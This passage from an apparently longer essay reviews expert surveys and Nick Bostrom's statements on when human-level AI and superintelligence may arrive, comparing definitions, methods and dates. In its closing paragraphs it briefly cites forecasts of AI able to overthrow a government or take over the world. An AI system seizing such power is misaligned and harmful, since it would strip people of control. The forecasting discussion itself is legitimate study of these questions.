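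Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. The headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats. Bostrom had asked his respondents how HLMI would affect humanity, and more than half of the TOP100 group gave at least a 15% chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll and was still worried. Bostrom also thought the medians in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates.

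Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two sets of results were entirely consistent. They are right about the dates. The TOP100 gave HLMI an even chance by 2050, and superintelligence an even chance within 30 years after that, so most of them should have picked "more than 25 years" if Etzioni had asked them. But a quarter of Etzioni's respondents said "never", which suggests they were a more sceptical group than Bostrom's, although superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI.

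Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his data and said that differences remained over many details.

### The larger surveys since 2016

The best-known later surveys went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about sixteen times as many as Müller and Bostrom's. Its response rate was only 15%, but the researchers paid people to take part and gave few hints about the subject beforehand. Fewer than 8% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. That makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but it also means that many respondents had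 not thought much about the question.

These surveys kept the term HLMI but used a more demanding definition: unaided machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nearly all of the change came in the fourteen months around the launch of ChatGPT. In 2023, researchers put this harder milestone 24 years away, slightly closer than Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put the easier one.

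The change of definition is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, for example, reports the newer surveys' results with the 2012–13 definition. The table shows the definitions side by side.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
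| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, 2022, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061, 2060, 2047 |
| The same surveys, asking about jobs | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2136, 2164, 2116 |

The last two rows describe almost the same achievement, yet the answers in 2023 are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They also found that the form of the question strongly affects the answers. They asked half of their respondents by what year HLMI would reach a given probability, and the others how probable it would be by a given year. In 2023 the 50% date was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second. Both of Bostrom's surveys used the first method, which tends to produce earlier dates, and choosing different respondents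 would not have removed that bias.

The newer dates were also calculated differently. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years people gave. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

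Opinion on the step from HLMI to superintelligence has changed much less. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be "vastly better" than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 50% chance within 30 years. In both 2022 and 2023, the figures were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. These are close to the TOP100's answers and well below the AGI group's.

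A newer panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The panel forecast when there would be an affordable AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert's middle date was 2050. Like the results of Müller and Bostrom's survey, with its missing "never" answers, that date leaves out the chance that it doesn't happen, here 20%. With that 20% included, the year by which the chance reaches 50% falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

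Other groups expect HLMI far sooner. In a survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the respondents expected it by 2030. Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety.

Critics of the 2012–13 survey suspected that enthusiasts had made its dates too early. On several milestones that can now be checked, experts' dates were too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Forecasts of AI companies'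 revenue were also too low. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, which is relevant because HLMI is defined by the work people do. Employment and GDP are only a partial check on HLMI forecasts, since they depend on how quickly employers adopt AI, whereas Grace and colleagues asked respondents to consider only what would be feasible.

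## What did Bostrom say about the date elsewhere, from 2000 to 2026?

While Bostrom noted in his postscripts that hardware was on or ahead of schedule, elsewhere he gave a later date for a milestone easier than superintelligence. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) argued that human-level AI "might well appear within the next half century", meaning by about 2050, some seventeen years after the horizon of the 1998 paper. The journal *Futures* printed the article in 2003 with five commentaries, and Bostrom mentioned in his reply to them that he had written it in 1999.

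The later date doesn't prove that he had become less confident, since saying that human-level AI might well arrive by 2050 is consistent with seeing a good case for superintelligence by 2033. But his 1997 essay had put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years above 50%, and if he still believed that, he could have called human-level AI likely by 2050. Instead he argued mostly about the burden of proof. He said that anyone who describes the world of 2050 and leaves out human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false. Perhaps he had developed doubts, or was being careful with readers new to the subject. In the reply he was firmer, and argued for assigning "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years.

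### The same hardware estimates, with a longer horizon

The article has the same two estimates of the brain's computing power as the 1998 paper, 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. But Bostrom now used a doubling time of two years, which he called conservative, instead of 12 or 18 months. He concluded that supercomputers would reach the upper estimate before 2019.

He doesn't show the calculation, but it works only if he started from IBM's plan for Blue Gene to reach 10^15 around 2005. Getting from there to 10^17 takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years, which gives 2018. Starting from the fastest machine that existed when he wrote, which he put at about 10^13, would have given about 2026. So the forecast relied on IBM's delivery date, which was three years too early. His date still held because supercomputers then improved faster than he had assumed, which roughly offset the delay.

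Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers didn't matter much, and for a horizon of 2050 he was right, because hardware that came ten or fifteen years late would still arrive in time. The main uncertainty was therefore software. He dropped the 1998 paper's weakest estimate, the guess that neuroscience would need about fifteen years. He described two ways of getting the software but gave no date for either. One was to copy how the brain learns, as in the 1998 paper. The other was uploading, in which tiny machines would take apart a frozen brain and record every neuron and synapse.

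He repeated his argument that faster chips would keep speeding up AI after it reached human level. If chip speed doubled every two years, the same AI would run 128 times as fast after fourteen years. But he now also allowed that AI research might run into diminishing returns once people had made the easy improvements, and he saw no clear way to predict whether it would.

Only one of the five commentators, Ellen Jenkins, directly disputed the 50-year claim. She objected that Bostrom had confused progress on AI's modest, immediate goals with progress towards its ambitious ones. Bostrom replied that he knew most AI research had modest goals and that his argument didn't depend on researchers aiming at anything grander. That reply is fair, because his argument relied on neuroscience to provide the software, but this made his date depend on a field whose pace he had just declined to estimate.

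Jerry Ravetz objected that as computers get faster, their programs get bulkier and buggier, which might cancel out the gains. Bostrom answered that this problem applied at most to classical AI, in which people write the rules by hand. He argued that brains work reliably with unreliable parts, so an AI modelled on the brain should tolerate faults too. Later developments fit this answer. The neural networks behind today's AI gained most of their abilities through training on more data with more computing, without a matching growth in handwritten code. However, they are not close copies of the brain, so their success doesn't show that he was right about modelling AI on it.

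### 2008 and 2009: dates for hardware, and none for AI

In 2008, the year of Postscript IV, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg published their roadmap for whole brain emulation. It gives 2019, 2033 and 2044 as the earliest years in which a supercomputer could run three increasingly detailed brain models. An emulation could come much later, because it would also require scanning a brain in enough detail and learning how its parts behave. Anyone who thought an emulation needed the middle level of detail therefore had little reason to expect one to produce superintelligence by 2033, the last year of the 1998 paper's horizon.

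The first of these dates slipped by about three years. The simplest model needed 10^18, and Frontier was the first machine to pass that on the TOP500 list, in June 2022. The second date looks likely to slip by much more. Its model needs 10^22, about twelve doublings beyond LineShine, the leader in late 2026. At the recent pace of one doubling every 23 months, the top machine would reach that level in about 2050.

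The next year Bostrom answered the website Edge's annual question for scientists and other thinkers, which for 2009 was "What will change everything?" In his short answer, *Superintelligence* (a title he reused for the book), Bostrom (2009) wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent. He thought that probably nobody was in a position to know whether it would take "a couple of decades, many decades, or centuries", so people should give each possibility "some non-trivial degree of credence".

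This fits Postscript IV. A couple of decades from 2009 is about 2030, so he still took an early date seriously, but he now spread the remaining probability over centuries. The 1998 paper contains nothing comparable about late arrival. He also linked AI less closely to neuroscience than before. He wrote that approaches inspired by biology seemed more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can take the brain apart piece by piece and already know that it works. But an approach unlike the brain, or a hybrid, "might well get there sooner".

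Bostrom was more definite about what would follow human-level AI. However long it took to reach that level, he thought the step to superintelligence would likely be much quicker. He described one type of scenario in which a machine keeps improving itself and becomes superintelligent within weeks or even hours.

### The book of 2014

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) opened his discussion of dates with the bad record of earlier forecasts. In the 1940s, people often expected machines with general intelligence in about twenty years. Since then the expected date had been receding "at a rate of one year per year", and many futurists still thought such machines were a couple of decades away.

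Bostrom called two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is close enough to get attention yet far enough away that several breakthroughs nobody can yet describe might happen in time. Shorter forecasts are easier to check against the present, because a technology that will have a big impact in five or ten years is usually in limited use already, and one that will reshape the world in under fifteen probably exists as a laboratory prototype. Twenty years may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

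Bostrom doesn't apply this to his own forecasts. The 1998 paper's horizon of about 36 years is well outside the sweet spot, but the fifteen years he allowed for neuroscience are close to it. That guess also has the weakness he describes, because it left room for discoveries he could only vaguely imagine.

He went on to say that the problem had proved harder than the pioneers thought, though nobody knows how much harder, and that their failed predictions don't show AI is impossible. This is a change from his earlier explanation. In the 1998 paper he blamed AI's long stall on weak hardware, and in 2000 he called the computers of the 1960s and 1970s "pitifully inadequate". In the book, he lists slow processors and small memories as just one cause among several, along with a shortage of data, poor methods for handling uncertainty, and above all the "combinatorial explosion", the way the number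 of possibilities multiplies as a problem gets longer.

His example is a program that proves theorems by trying every combination of steps. If there are five options at each step, a five-line proof means checking 5^5, or 3,125, combinations, which is easy. A fifty-line proof means checking 5^50, or about 8.9×10^34. Even at one combination per operation, a computer running at the paper's upper estimate for the brain, 10^17 operations a second, would need about 28 billion years. For problems like this, better methods matter far more than faster machines. A forecast made by counting doublings of computing power therefore leaves out much of what determines the date.

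The book therefore doesn't predict when hardware will match the brain. In the first chapter, Bostrom says that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rely on curve-fitting or on extrapolating economic growth. In chapter 2, he treats hardware as a limit on particular routes. Recreating human intelligence by simulating its evolution would take more computing than another century of Moore's law could supply. Whole brain emulation also needs powerful computers, along with much better scanning and models of neurons. Drawing on the roadmap, he suggests that the technology for emulation might be ready around mid-century, with wide uncertainty. Despite these limits, researchers could still find a design that needs less computing.

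He turned to the 2012–13 survey for a date. He added the view of Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher and historian of the field, who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Judging by interviews with about two dozen researchers, Bostrom thought Nilsson's view was fairly representative, although some confidently expected HLMI between 2020 and 2040 and others thought it would never come.

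Bostrom thought his respondents' medians put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, "or even 2100", seemed too low to him, even assuming that no disaster interrupted science. He also gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence following soon after HLMI. So he expected a possibly longer wait and then a faster change, much as he had in 2009. Both opinions are still in the 2016 paperback.

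He supported the late dates mainly with the field's record. AI researchers had made mistakes in both directions, but they more typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work robustly in the real world and overrated their own favourite technique. The same chapter contains an example of the opposite mistake. Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year, and Bostrom calculated that at this rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. A new method then sped up progress, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie the following year. One board game is thin evidence about general intelligence, but it shows that extrapolating a trend can give a date that is too late.

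Bostrom drew only a "weak conclusion" from the surveys. He thought it might be reasonable, until better data are available, to believe that HLMI has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He added that superintelligence might follow fairly soon after HLMI. He didn't need a stronger conclusion for the rest of the book, because he held that the risks would deserve the utmost seriousness even if the probability were known to be moderately small.

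### Does the book agree with Postscript IV?

The statements are hard to line up because they concern different events, and most of them contain no probability.

| Year | Event | What Bostrom gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Human-level AI | "Might well" appear by about 2050 |
| 2003 | Machines outsmart humans | "Substantial probability" within 50 years |
| 2008 (Postscript IV) | Superintelligence | Less than 50% by 2033 |
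| 2008 (roadmap) | Supercomputers able to run a brain emulation | 2019, 2033 or 2044 at the earliest, depending on the level of detail |
| 2009 | Human-level AI | Some credence each for a couple of decades, many decades and centuries |
| 2014 | HLMI | "Fairly sizeable chance" by mid-century; more than a 10% chance of none by 2075 or even 2100 |

The book doesn't give a probability for 2033, but the survey medians he discusses there allow a rough estimate. The year 2033 is eleven eighteenths of the way from 2022 to 2040. If the chance of HLMI rises in a straight line from 10% to 50% between those years, then:

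10% + (11 ÷ 18) × 40% ≈ 34%

That is below 50%, so the medians are compatible with Postscript IV. But the calculation is crude, because it assumes that probability rises in a straight line and combines medians from two separate questions, which need not describe any one person's beliefs. The result also depends a good deal on whose answers are used. The same calculation gives about 24% from the answers of the most cited researchers and 16% from Nilsson's.

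These figures are also for HLMI, whereas Postscript IV is about superintelligence, which would presumably come later. Respondents assumed that nothing would seriously disrupt science, while Bostrom's "all-things-considered" probability had to include that risk. Both differences would make the chance of superintelligence by 2033 lower than 34%. Bostrom believed that superintelligence would follow HLMI quickly, which would shrink the first difference but not reverse it. His doubts about the medians concerned late dates, so they may lower the figure for 2033, but by an unknown amount.

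This agreement is a weak test, since any figure under 50% would have passed. The book is more useful for the reasons it gives. Bostrom gave a probability in Postscript IV without explaining it. Six years later, in the book, he pointed to the poor record of AI forecasts and the difficulty of getting systems to work outside the laboratory, and he no longer treated hardware as the main obstacle. He may have had the same reasons in 2008.

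### From "not imminent" to "a year or two"

For some years after the book, Bostrom's public remarks on timing stayed broad. In 2019 he told *Business Insider* that climate change would not be the "biggest change we see this century" (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). He was comparing it with AI, so he evidently expected AI to have enormous effects before 2100, a range of about eighty years.

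In a 2025 interview with the Australian futurist Adam Ford, he said that one could not confidently exclude a timeline of a year or two. This was a clear change from 2009, when he wrote that human-level AI did not seem imminent. But he did not forecast that AI would arrive that soon. Someone who gives it a 5% chance of arriving within two years can't confidently exclude it either, so his remark is compatible with a median date well after 2033.

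He gave the pace of recent progress as his reason. In remarks to the *London Standard* that Al-Sibai quotes, he said he was "quite impressed by the speed of developments" over the past several years, and that the world appeared to be "on the track towards" artificial general intelligence. In 1997 he had to argue from the speed of computers, because no AI system came anywhere near general intelligence, but by the time of these remarks he could look at what AI systems do.

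His remarks in the book help to explain why that evidence would change his view. He wrote that a technology that will have a big impact within ten years is normally in limited use already. If so, very short timelines are plausible only when something like the technology exists, and by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using AI systems that could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. He also reported a common view that understanding language as well as an adult does is about as hard as building human-level AI, so anyone who achieved the first would have achieved, or nearly achieved, the second. Whether language models understand language in this sense is disputed, but they have come much closer than anything available in 2014.

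In an interview with the news outlet Coda Story, Bostrom described humanity as approaching a critical juncture that would lead either to a kind of utopia or to extinction or some comparably bad fate. He remarked in passing that "these days I don't think in terms of that many years", but gave no date or probability. He was referring to the outcome of the transition to superintelligence, which is broader than the arrival of a particular machine.

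Interviewers have also begun asking him about shorter timescales. Atlantic Re:think's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), a podcast conversation from May with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, has a segment headed "Timeline predictions: Next year vs. next five years". Two decades earlier, the choice would have been between decades and centuries. Bostrom doesn't seem to expect a deliberate pause to delay superintelligence by much. He favoured a brief slowdown just before superintelligence when he appeared on *The Joe Rogan Experience* in July 2026, according to Shortform's *#2525*, but doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible under commercial and international competition.

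Bostrom's 2026 paper on optimal timing is about when superintelligence should arrive, not when it will. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarizes the paper's answer as a usually modest delay, often a few months to several years.

Some other forecasters had by then gone further than Bostrom. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also reports, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development. Many remained sceptical of such dates. The philosopher Toby Ord, a former colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July that his median date for AI capable of taking over the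 world was 2038.
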